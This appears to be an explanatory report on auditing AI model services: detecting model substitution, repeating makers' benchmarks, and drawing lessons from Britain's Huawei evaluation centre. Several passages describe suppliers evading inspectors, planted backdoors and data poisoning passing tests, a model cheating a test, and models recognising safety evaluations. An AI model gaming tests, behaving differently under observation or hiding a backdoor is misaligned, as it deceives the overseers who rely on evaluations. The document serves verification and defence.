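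Their preferred measure counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. The inspector averages this count over pairs of reference answers (A), over pairs of answers from the service (B), and over mixed pairs with one answer from each (C). The distance between the two sets is

A + B − 2C.

If both sets of answers come from the same model, mixed pairs (one answer from each set) agree about as often as pairs from the same set, and the distance is close to zero. Suppose reference answers agree with each other at 12 of 50 positions on average, the service's answers at 14, and mixed pairs at 10. The distance is 12 + 14 − 2 × 10 = 6. To find out whether 6 is large, the inspector shuffles all the answers into two random piles and recalculates the distance, perhaps a thousand times. If fewer than 5 percent of the shuffles produce a distance of 6 or more, the inspector concludes that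 the service differs from the reference.

In trials with 25 questions and ten answers to each, the test typically detected quantized and watermarked versions of a model 77 percent of the time. Gao and colleagues then tried it on Meta's Llama models as offered by nine companies in the summer of 2024. They tested 31 endpoints, each a particular model on a particular company's service. Eleven gave answers that differed significantly from those produced by the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

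Every Perplexity endpoint failed. Its version of the smallest Llama 3 model was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Its answers were also less varied than the reference copy's, which a different setting for choosing words could have caused, so the result doesn't prove that Perplexity had swapped the model. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and states that the company did not see the results before publication.

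Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, examined suppliers that try to avoid detection. When only a fifth of a service's answers came from a quantized version of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, Gao and colleagues' test flagged the service about as rarely as it would flag an honest one. Programs trained to tell quantized models from the originals by their writing did no better than chance.

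### Why identical weights give different answers

A model normally chooses each token partly at random, and a setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. The same question can get different answers even at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most probable token and should therefore give the same answer every time. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that ran a large Qwen model 1,000 times on the same input at temperature zero and got 80 different answers.

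The same model can answer the same question differently because of rounding, which also makes training hard to repeat exactly. A GPU handles several customers' requests in one batch, and the order in which it adds numbers, which affects the rounding, can depend on the size of the batch, the type of chip and the software. If two words have scores of 10.001 and 10.000, a rounding difference of 0.002 can reverse their order, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different word. Cai and colleagues sent 100 questions at temperature zero to commercial services and to their own copies of two models, and the answers never matched exactly, so an inspector who required exact matches would wrongly accuse honest providers.

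A provider's choices have larger effects. It may add a hidden system prompt, exclude improbable words or penalise repetition. Sometimes the provider does not intend the change. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, mention three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X got a version of the chatbot Grok with an altered system prompt. Its developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two and a bad update for the third.

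Companies that host Moonshot AI's Kimi models have also had trouble reproducing the original. Moonshot published a tool that sends a fixed set of prompts to another company's service. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* explains that the tool compares the service's tool calls, which are the model's instructions to other software, with those from Moonshot's own API. Karvonen and colleagues report that some hosts were only 61 to 72 percent similar to the reference.

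An honest host can also produce such a gap by mistake. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer debugged Kimi's tool calls on vLLM, a popular program for running models, after the initial results fell far short of Moonshot's. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* presents a broader tool, released with Kimi K2.6, and gives official scores on tests of mathematics and image understanding. These tools help an honest host find its mistakes, but a dishonest host can easily pass them by recognising the published questions and sending them to the real model.

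### How many questions does it take?

Suppose the triage service secretly sends 10 percent of its requests to a cheaper model. If the importer could recognise every substituted answer, 29 requests would give it a 95 percent chance of catching at least one, because 0.9²⁹ is about 0.05. But a single answer is rarely conclusive, so the importer has to count unusual answers.

Say that 1 percent of the declared model's answers look unusual, and 30 percent of the cheaper model's do. The service's overall rate is then

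0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.9%.

In 200 requests, the importer should see about 2 unusual answers from an honest service and about 8 from this one. If it flags any service that gives six or more, it will wrongly flag an honest service 1.6 percent of the time and catch the dishonest one 80 percent of the time. It would catch the dishonest service 55 percent of the time with 100 requests and a threshold of four, and 97 percent of the time with 400 requests and a threshold of nine.

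*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of whether a remote service runs the model it declares. The inspector runs the declared model over each of the service's answers to measure how improbable the words are, compared with what the model would normally write. An honest provider's settings tend to shift all the answers together, so the program first finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch. It then counts the answers whose improbability is still more than three standard deviations above the expected level. The researchers set the alarm threshold by running the declared model under 16 to 19 plausible configurations and choosing a value high enough for all of them.

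The table shows how often the test detected 10 percent substitution when the declared model was Qwen3.8-27B and the answers were at most 30 tokens long. The researchers made the mixtures themselves, using substitute answers from real services.

| Model that answered 10 percent of requests | 100 requests | 200 requests | 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release | 19 percent | 33 percent | 62 percent |
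| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a related model | 47 percent | 73 percent | 96 percent |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 97 percent | 100 percent | 100 percent |

A test with 200 requests cost less than 16 cents in API charges. In the main trials with short answers, Gao and colleagues' test never detected 10 percent substitution with 200 requests when it was adapted to use the same rule for setting the threshold.

False alarms occurred in no more than 7 percent of tests on any of 26 ordinary honest endpoints. But one provider that openly adds its own system prompt triggered the alarm in 79 percent of tests with short answers and 99 percent of those with long ones. The triage importer would therefore need the exact system prompt before testing.

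The test also misses some substitutions. It detected the previous Qwen release at most 7 percent of the time when that model ran on its developer's own platform and gave long answers, even when the model handled a quarter of 400 requests. Services with 4-bit weights passed when the answers were short, so the test might not show whether the triage API runs the 4-bit assistant or the 16-bit one.

### What the resellers were selling

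Zhang and colleagues found evidence of model substitution at three unofficial resellers. At two of them, the endpoint sold as OpenAI's GPT-5 gave answers most like those of GLM-4, a small open-weight model from China. At the third, the endpoint sold as GPT-4o-mini resembled a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters.

Zhang and colleagues checked how reliable such results are by building six endpoints, three that ran the model they advertised and three that didn't. Their identification tool, LLMmap, wrongly flagged the first group 3 percent of the time and missed the second group 5 percent of the time. The corresponding error rates for Gao and colleagues' test were about 5 and 19 percent.

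Ordinary benchmarks are a poor substitute for these tests. The small Qwen model scored 43 percent on a set of difficult science questions, close to GPT-4o-mini's 45 percent. Only a harder mathematics test separated them clearly, with Qwen scoring 3 percent and GPT-4o-mini 14 percent.

Gemini 2.5 Flash did far worse on medical questions through the resellers than through Google, yet LLMmap identified it as Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three. If LLMmap was right, a hospital using a reseller could have had the correct model and still received dangerous answers.

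### Watching for changes

Repeating a full test every hour to see whether the service has changed would be expensive. Chauvin and colleagues found a much cheaper check for services that return token probabilities. The inspector sends the single letter "x", asks for one token, and records the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These vary slightly between requests, so the inspector averages them over several requests and uses a permutation test to check whether the average has changed. In trials on models with up to 8 billion parameters, the check could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning.

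Checking one endpoint every hour would cost about 14 cents a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. They asked several providers to explain, but two did not reply and two declined to give details.

This check does not show whether a detected change comes from a new model or just new software on the server. It also needs token probabilities, and on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for model APIs, only 23 percent of reachable endpoints returned them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) addresses the same problem using only the access an ordinary user has.

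The triage importer could run a full comparison before the first sale and then monitor the service with lighter tests, repeating the full comparison whenever the model seems to have changed. The maker would need to announce legitimate updates in advance and supply the new weights. Frequent testing produces more false alarms. A monthly test with a 5 percent error rate has a 46 percent chance of wrongly flagging an honest service at least once a year, so the importer should repeat any failed test with new questions before accusing anyone.

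### Suppliers that recognise the inspector

A supplier could run the declared model only for people who look like inspectors, much as some carmakers programmed engines to run cleaner during emissions tests. Cai and colleagues describe a supplier that compares incoming questions with well-known test sets and sends any matches to the declared model. A prompt of "x" sent every hour would be just as easy to spot. Zhang and colleagues did not contact the resellers they were auditing, because doing so might have changed how the services behaved.

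A dishonest supplier would also benefit from recognising only some of the test questions. If the triage maker spots half of them, the cheaper model answers 5 percent of the importer's questions instead of 10. In Mei and colleagues' trials with the related Qwen model, the same drop cut the detection rate with 200 short answers from 73 percent to 23.

Inspectors therefore need to look like customers. European authorities can buy products under a cover identity, which for a remote service means opening an ordinary account and asking the kinds of questions customers ask. They should also test at the hours when customers normally use the service. Chauvin and colleagues point out that providers might switch to lighter models when traffic is heavy, and inspectors who test only in the middle of the night would miss this, however many questions they ask.

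Using a fake customer may not work for the triage assistant, because the maker probably sells only to hospitals and can check whether a hospital exists. The authority would need a real hospital's help.

It may be better to check the service's answers to real questions than to send it test questions. Mei and colleagues' method needs only one answer to each question and scores the answers after the service returns them. A hospital could save a few hundred real questions and answers and run the test on its own server, so that the test sends no patient data outside the building. The maker could prepare for this only by giving the hospital the declared model all the time. Somebody would first have to set the test's threshold using medical questions, since the published trials used everyday conversations, code and mathematics.

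### Evidence that the supplier can provide

The signed hardware reports that can be used to verify a training run can also be used to verify which model a remote service runs. At the start of each session, the hospital's software would check that the report contains the hash of the declared weights, and send nothing if it doesn't. The report also has to be tied to the key that encrypts the session. Otherwise the maker could present a report from one machine and answer from another.

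Cai and colleagues found that protection reduced the output of an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU by 3 percent when the machine handled 64 requests at once and by 15 percent when it handled one. A 70-billion-parameter model spread over several GPUs could lose more output. The reports also have the same weaknesses here as they do for training.

Karvonen and colleagues propose a method that needs no special chips. The supplier and the inspector agree on a seed, a number that makes a program produce the same "random" numbers every time. To choose a word, the service adds one of these numbers to each candidate's score and picks the word with the highest total. Suppose "urgent" scores 5.0 and "serious" scores 4.8, and the seed gives them 0.1 and 0.6. The totals are 5.1 and 5.4, so the service should write "serious".

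The inspector runs its own copy of the model over the finished answer and repeats these sums. If the service wrote "urgent" instead, the inspector records the gap of 0.3 between the two totals. Rounding causes a few small gaps, while a different model causes more and larger ones. In the experiments, more than 98 percent of an honest service's tokens matched exactly, and about 300 tokens were enough to detect 4-bit quantization almost perfectly. An importer that has the weights of the declared version could use this test to determine whether the triage API runs the 4-bit or the 16-bit assistant.

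At temperature zero there is no randomness, so the importer could use this method today without agreeing on a seed. A dishonest supplier could respond by running the declared model only for requests at temperature zero.

The supplier can also send a compact record of the model's activations with each answer, which the inspector checks by recomputing it. With these records, Karvonen and colleagues needed only two tokens to detect 4-bit quantization. But a record shows only that the declared model processed the text, not that it wrote it. A supplier could write the answer with a cheaper model, then run the declared model over it to produce the record. This might still save money, because by Karvonen and colleagues' figures a GPU processes existing text three to five times as fast as it writes new text. Their argument that cheating would save nothing, because the supplier would have to run the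 declared model anyway, therefore seems a little too strong.

Zero-knowledge proofs could show that an answer came from particular weights without revealing them, which makes them attractive for closed models. But they take far too long to generate. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 system that needed 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. Cai and colleagues tested a slightly larger model, which generated 117 tokens per second without hardware protection. At that speed, proving a token takes roughly 300,000 times as long as generating it.

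An estimate based on a 2024 system is that a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion parameters would take 18 days, plus 23 days of preparation. Newer systems may be faster, but a nurse needs the triage assistant's answer in seconds.

### Closed models and deposited copies

Most of these tests require the inspector to run the declared model, which is impossible if only the developer has the weights. The inspector can compare a reseller's service with the developer's own API, as Zhang and colleagues did. To check the developer, the inspector can record answers on the day of the official assessment and compare later answers with them. This may reveal a change, but a service that ran the wrong model that day would keep passing as long as it kept using the same model.

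The supplier could also deposit a copy of the model with an authority or an independent laboratory. A hash alone would not be enough, because the inspector has to send queries to the deposited copy. Ideally, the laboratory would also run the official tests on that copy, so that the test report and the later comparisons referred to the same weights. The supplier would have to deposit a new copy for each update.

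The triage maker would have little reason to refuse, since it already gives hospitals the weights of the installed version. A large developer would object more strongly, because its weights may be worth billions and every extra copy is another one that could be stolen. The developer could instead keep the reference copy on its own premises, on a machine that signs a report of which weights it has loaded, and let the inspector query it there.

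The European Commission could use its powers of access to general-purpose models to make this comparison without taking a copy away. A national authority checking a hospital product has the power to buy it and take it apart, but that is of little use for a remote service, because a subscription does not include the weights.

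## Does the declared model behave as its documents say?

An exact match between the delivered files and the declared ones doesn't show that the model behaves as its maker claims. The triage assistant could be exactly the declared model and still rank a heart attack below a sprained ankle. An inspector can check most stated results by repeating the tests and calculating how much of any difference might be due to chance, but no practical number of tests can rule out a backdoor.

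### Repeating the maker's tests

A test score depends on the test set-up as well as the model's weights. To repeat a result, the inspector needs the same questions, prompts, tools, settings and scoring rules, because small differences can change the score a lot. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US standards agency NIST that tests AI models, reported in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) that this Chinese open-weight model scored 5 to 10 percent lower on mathematics without a prompt recommended by its maker, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI). The prompt only tells the model how to lay out its answer.

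CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers with Z.ai's recommended settings. It chose the 8-bit version because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its own customers. It also reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check that it had set the model up properly and that quantization had not made it much worse. The triage inspector should start the same way, because if the first few results don't match, the inspector may have made a mistake.

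The inspector and the maker also need to score answers the same way. If only the maker counts an answer as correct when it is one category too urgent, they will get different scores from identical answers. The inspector should also read some of the model's work to see how it reached its answers. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that GLM-5.2's successor cheated in a test by the security company Irregular. Repeating a test like that could reproduce the score without showing that the model has the ability the test is meant to measure.

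An inspector can repeat only the tests that the maker has reported. Z.ai published no results for GLM-5.2's ability to carry out cyberattacks, its resistance to hijacking or its safeguards, so CAISI had no stated figures to check in three of the four areas it assessed.

### Is 88 percent close enough to 92?

Suppose the triage maker's documents state that the assistant puts 92 percent of patients in the right category. The inspector tries 500 cases and the assistant gets 440 right, or 88 percent. The standard error is

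√(0.88 × 0.12 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.0145.

The 95 percent confidence interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 85.2 to 90.8 percent, which excludes the stated 92 percent. If the assistant's true accuracy were 92 percent, it would score 88 percent or lower only about once in a thousand tests.

But the maker's figure also comes from a sample. If the maker tested 500 different cases, the standard error of the difference is

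√(0.92 × 0.08 ÷ 500 + 0.88 × 0.12 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.019.

The gap is then 4 points, with a margin of error of 3.7 points, so it is barely large enough to rule out chance. If the maker tested only 200 cases, the margin is 4.7 points and chance could explain the whole gap.

If both sides used the same 500 cases, the inspector can learn more by comparing the answers case by case. Suppose the two runs differ on 30 cases, of which the maker's run got 25 right and the inspector's got 5. Chance alone would split the 30 about evenly and produce a split this uneven only about three times in 10,000. Authorities should therefore ask makers for the result of every case as well as the total.

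With this set-up and these cases, the assistant probably gets fewer than 92 percent right, but the inspector cannot yet conclude that the maker lied. The inspector may have left out a recommended prompt or chosen harder cases, or the maker may have tested an earlier version. A fair next step is to show the maker the full set-up and ask it to find the cause of the lower score.

The authority should also decide in advance how large a shortfall matters. If the authority allows 2 points for differences in set-up, the assistant fails only if the whole interval is below 90 percent. With 500 cases, the interval reaches 90.8 percent, so the assistant does not fail. If the assistant still scored 88 percent on 2,000 cases, the interval would be 86.6 to 89.4 percent and it would fail. These formulas also assume that the cases are independent, which is doubtful if many come from one hospital. NIST AI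 800-3 argues that evaluators should explicitly adopt a statistical model for analysing their results.

An overall score can hide the most dangerous errors. If 20 of the 500 patients had heart attacks and the assistant recognised all of them, it could still miss up to 14 percent of heart attacks in the long run. An authority that is concerned about missed heart attacks needs a test with several hundred heart attack cases.

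### Government tests of Chinese models

The closest existing practice is CAISI's series of reports on Chinese models. In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. The American models did better on nearly all of them, with the widest gaps in software engineering and cybersecurity.

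Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 mini cost 35 percent less on average than the best DeepSeek model for the same results. It also reports that DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert it from a user's task, and that DeepSeek's models gave four times as many inaccurate and misleading answers to politically sensitive questions.

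The comparison warrants caution. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick declared that "American AI dominates" when he announced it, according to NIST, which is part of his department. An agency that tests foreign products while its minister promotes domestic ones has an obvious conflict of interest. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that the evaluators were more careful, describing their findings as preliminary and limited to the areas tested.

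Some later results went against American interests, which makes the series more credible. CAISI (2026) reported in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to use than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. The finding on hijacking also did not extend to every Chinese developer, since publicly known hijacking attacks never succeeded in CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2.

The report on V4 Pro also shows that accurate test results can mislead. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on a set of difficult science questions. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, some of which nobody outside could have trained on, it was closer to a model released eight months earlier. On one private test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 44 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent.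 CAISI had committed to its set of tests before seeing the results, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look worst.

An authority should repeat the maker's tests to check whether the documents report the results accurately, and add new, private tests to check whether the model has the abilities claimed. The maker cannot check private tests for mistakes, so the authority could let an independent laboratory examine the questions in confidence.

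The security comparisons have another weakness. In the July report on GLM-5.2, the American models ran with safeguards added by their developers, and the Chinese models ran without any. The comparison is fair for a company choosing between an American service and a Chinese model run on its own servers, but it does not show which model is safer without added safeguards.

Scores are not always comparable between reports. When CAISI (2025) measured censorship in the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking, it used a larger set of questions than in the DeepSeek evaluation and warned readers not to compare the scores directly.

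Other governments have begun similar work. In July 2026, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute jointly tested Kimi K3, which scored 32 percent on a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, according to CAISI. GLM-5.2 had scored 21 percent. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 also completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. This shows that the model can complete such an attack, but ten attempts give little idea of how often, and the 95 percent confidence interval for its success rate runs from 0.3 to 45 percent. The simulated network also had no active defenders.

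In October, Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own evaluation of GLM-5.3 and found it more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The House Homeland Security Committee reports that NIST had also judged it the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks so far. Agreement between two governments is better evidence than either result alone, especially if they design their tests separately.

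These evaluations mainly measure what a model can do, and a regulator checking a hospital product would need its own tests. NIST also lists an agreement under which CAISI will support evaluation when federal agencies buy AI. Evaluation at purchase is closer to an import check, because a buyer can refuse a product that fails.

### How a backdoor gets through testing

If one in a million ordinary inputs contained a backdoor's trigger, a test of 10,000 of them, chosen at random, would have about a 1 percent chance of including the trigger. An attacker can also choose a trigger that never appears in ordinary use. Models with such backdoors can therefore pass standard safety evaluations, as *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) notes.

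A model's maker could plant a backdoor, but so could an outsider who gets poisoned text into the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how much text this takes. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data, which taught the models to write gibberish in response to a trigger.

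The attack worked on models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were not enough. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest models' training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and a subtler one, such as giving certain patients a lower priority, might take more documents. The triage assistant's base model is also more than five times as large as the biggest model in the study. In a smaller experiment with a different backdoor, further training on clean data gradually weakened the effect. Still, the study suggests that an honest maker could unknowingly sell a model with a backdoor. The backdoor could come from an undeclared patient forum in the training set.

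### Undetectable in theory

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some backdoors are impossible to detect in practice. Their example is a bank that hires a firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm keeps a secret key, which lets it alter any application very slightly so that the model approves it. If the model h gives the answer +1 or −1, the key turns an input x into a nearby input x′ for which

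h(x′) = −h(x).

One version of their backdoor can be added to any such model. It uses digital signatures, so finding an input that triggers it without the key would be as hard as forging a signature. The proof applies to inspectors who can only query the model, and an inspector with access to the weights might notice the added parts.

Another version is undetectable even to an inspector who has the weights and the training data. The firm follows the prescribed training method but tampers with the method's random numbers. Distinguishing the result from a clean model would require solving mathematical problems that researchers believe are infeasible to solve. But the proof covers only two simple kinds of model, not large language models trained in the usual way. It also does not apply if the bank supplies the random numbers or can verify that the firm drew them fairly.

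*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves, more reassuringly, that if an attacker can plant a backdoor using only the labels on a model's training examples, a defender with as many examples as the attacker used can learn the rule that recognises its triggers. The attacker has to teach the model this rule, so the defender can learn it by training a model in the same way. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the proof.

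The two results are compatible, because Kaneko's result does not cover a maker that edits the weights or the random numbers directly. It also assumes the defender already has examples of inputs that set off the backdoor. The triage importer has none, and most of the difficulty is in finding the first one.

### Detection in 2026

Tools for detecting backdoors have improved. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that does not need to know the trigger or the hidden behaviour in advance. It detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoors produced a fixed output. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21 percent. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, and the scanner may miss triggers that vary or depend on context.

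Other tools look for signs of a backdoor in a model's activations. The same paper cites research in which simple detectors, without any information about the trigger, recognised almost perfectly when a model was about to misbehave. A hospital could use such a detector to block an answer before a nurse sees it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that found prompts resembling the trigger of a backdoored Llama 2 model, although none of them set off the backdoor. Such prompts would help an investigator narrow the search for the trigger.

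The triage importer could use the tools that read activations on the installed version only. Researchers have also tested these tools mainly on backdoors that other researchers planted. A supplier who knows how the tools work may be able to plant one that they miss, so a clean scan is reassuring but not conclusive.

### Political subjects and insecure code

In November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when a request mentioned subjects that are politically sensitive in China, such as Tibet. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) explains that CrowdStrike first gave plain programming requests to DeepSeek-R1 and several other leading models to measure a normal rate of security flaws for comparison. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) states that in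 many cases DeepSeek-R1's code was about as good as that of other leading models of the time.

*CrowdStrike Finds Bias Triggers That Weaken DeepSeek-R1 Code Safety* (Underhill, 2025) reports that adding the sensitive subjects raised the rate of flaws by nearly 50 percent. This is a relative increase, so if 20 of every 100 programs had a serious flaw before, nearly 30 would have one afterwards.

The result does not show that DeepSeek intended the flaws. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that the company had trained the model to write insecure code, according to Cybersecurity Help's *DeepSeek-R1 produces flawed code*. CrowdStrike suggested that training the model to follow the Chinese Communist Party's values may have taught it to associate certain words with something negative, which affected its code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning that training for one purpose causes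 bad behaviour in unrelated tasks. Deliberate sabotage could produce the same number of flaws, so an investigator would need DeepSeek's training data or internal messages to tell the two apart.

In an earlier CrowdStrike experiment, described in OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), DeepSeek wrote worse code, or refused to help, when the intended user belonged to a group that Beijing disfavours. This supports the later finding but does not independently replicate it, because CrowdStrike produced both results. A good replication would use another team's programming tasks and add neutral text of similar length to some requests, to check whether any irrelevant detail makes the code worse. It would also test models from other countries on subjects that are sensitive there.

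The triage inspector can borrow this design by describing the same patient to the assistant twice, changing only an irrelevant detail such as the patient's home town, and checking whether the priority changes. This could reveal a serious fault, intentional or not, but only if the inspector thinks to vary the right detail.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may recognise a test without any help from its supplier, even if the inspector runs it on a private server. In June 2026, the Singapore laboratory Neo Research reported that models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI had gone within a few months from almost never recognising tests to recognising them nearly as often as American models. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored nearly 80 percent on this measure. The researchers used fictional scenarios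 that threatened the model's goals or continued operation, and DeepSeek's V4 Pro noted in its reasoning that its scenario was probably fictional.

A model can recognise a test without behaving differently because of it. To check whether its behaviour changes, an inspector can compare its results on realistic cases with its results on obviously artificial ones that are equally difficult. Difficulty is hard to match, though, so a lower score on real emergency notes may only mean that real notes are messier. The safest course is to rely mostly on realistic cases. The triage inspector could use old hospital records with the names removed, which should look much like the assistant's everyday work.

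### When fine-tuning undoes the safety claims

A test report describes the model as it was when the maker tested it. If the importer or a hospital later fine-tunes the model, the results may no longer apply.

Removing a model's safeguards is cheap if its weights are public. The House Homeland Security Committee puts the cost for Zhipu's newest model at a few thousand dollars of computing. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its safeguards intact and describes the results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

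An importer can also weaken the safeguards by accident. If it fine-tunes the triage assistant on thousands of local cases that all contain helpful answers, the assistant may get better at ranking patients but start prescribing drugs when asked. Including examples of refusals should help. Souly and colleagues included them when they fine-tuned a small Llama model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, and the model still refused the same kind of requests without the trigger.

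The importer should repeat the maker's safety tests after every change to the weights. If the assistant refused 392 of 400 requests for a prescription before fine-tuning and 360 afterwards, chance could not plausibly explain the drop (z ≈ 4.8). The importer would then have to repair the model or go back to the maker's version.

Fine-tuning does not reliably remove backdoors either. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* concludes that ordinary safety training cannot be relied on to do so, although more specialised methods have reduced the risk in some tested models. An importer that fine-tunes a model could therefore weaken its documented safeguards while leaving an undisclosed backdoor in place.

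## What do earlier checks on imported software teach?

Officials have checked the software in regulated products for decades. This has worked best when only the maker may alter the machine and officials hold an approved copy of its software. Britain had much more trouble checking Huawei's telecoms equipment, even though its inspectors could read the source code.

### Britain's Huawei centre

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre opened in Banbury in November 2010 under an agreement between the Chinese company and the British government. Its staff examined the source code of Huawei equipment used in British networks. Huawei owned and funded the centre, but the staff needed the same security clearance as intelligence officers. A board chaired by the head of the National Cyber Security Centre, with a Huawei executive as deputy chair, reported on the centre's work every year. The centre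 had 39 staff at the end of 2020, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021*.

A program called a compiler translates source code into a binary, a file of instructions for the processor, and operators install the binary. The centre therefore had to show that the code it had read produced the binaries in British networks, because Huawei could otherwise have supplied binaries built from different code.

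The centre first tried this in 2011 but failed because a team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending only part of the source code (HCSEC Oversight Board, 2020). The team may have been taking a shortcut rather than trying to deceive, but the inspectors had been reading incomplete programs. Huawei sent all the code again in 2017, and every new package contained more code than before (HCSEC Oversight Board, 2018).

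Even with the full source code, the UK's Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) could not reliably produce matching binaries. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2019) blamed Huawei's build process, the steps that turn source code into a finished binary. Huawei's build computers still contained code from earlier builds, and some tools could produce different output from the same input. Components with the same version number sometimes differed significantly, so version numbers were no more reliable than those in an AI model's documents.

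After a lot of joint work, one broadband product had a repeatable build, but no British operator could install that version because it depended on things their networks didn't have. The centre and the NCSC then decided that Huawei should redesign its build process from scratch, and questioned whether it was useful to keep matching binaries until it did.

By the end of 2019, the centre had verified eight builds. It accepted differences between files if it could easily explain them. Huawei still treated each match as a special project for Britain. The country's four mobile operators also used five versions of the same 5G base station, so the inspectors had to analyse different code for each operator. The 2021 report again puts the number of builds at eight, and records Huawei's promise to cover all official releases for British networks from December 2020.

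The inspectors were much better at finding flaws. In 2018, they reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators. The NCSC attributed the defects to poor engineering and did not believe the Chinese state had caused them. But the work was slow. A staff of 38, who also had other duties, completed 39 product evaluations that year.

The board argued that finding so many problems showed the arrangement was working. That is a fair claim about the search for flaws, but after ten years the centre could link the code it had read to the software in use for only a few products. In 2018, 2019 and 2020, the board offered only "limited assurance" about Huawei's equipment.

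American sanctions then forced Huawei to replace components, and the NCSC doubted that it could still give enough assurance about some of the new products. In 2022, the government ordered 35 operators to remove Huawei from their public 5G networks by the end of 2027, according to the UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022). City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* says that the government had published no annual report since 2021. The responsible ministry has since replaced the oversight committee with "stronger departmental governance arrangements", according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell whether Huawei kept its promise about matching builds.

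### Reproducible builds

A build is reproducible if two parties who compile the same source code with the same tools get identical files. Anyone can then check a published binary by compiling the source and comparing hashes. If several unrelated people get the same hash as the publisher, an attacker who tampered with the publisher's build would have had to tamper with all of theirs too.

Most software isn't reproducible unless its programmers make an effort. A compiler may write the time of the build into the file, so two builds a second apart have different hashes. Folder names and the order in which a computer lists its files can also change the result. Programmers can fix these problems by using a standard date, sorting the files and recording the exact version of every tool. Volunteers have done this for more than nine in ten packages in Debian, a widely used free operating system.

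The HCSEC Oversight Board described matching binaries as a normal side effect of modern software engineering. A post on a cryptography mailing list, *UK "HCSEC" UK-cleared engineers try to prove Huawei gear secure*, objects that it was unfair to criticise only Huawei, because other makers of operating systems and device software seldom produce matching binaries either. The objection has some force, but a company that sells equipment for critical networks in a country that distrusts it has more reason than most to make the effort.

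A reproducible build shows only that the binary came from the source code. In 1984, the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed that a compiler can insert a backdoor that appears nowhere in the source. Two people using the same corrupted compiler would get identical files, both with the backdoor. The source code itself can also contain a backdoor, so somebody still has to read it. The HCSEC Oversight Board warned that matching binaries are not evidence of a product's quality or security.

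### Slot machines and voting machines

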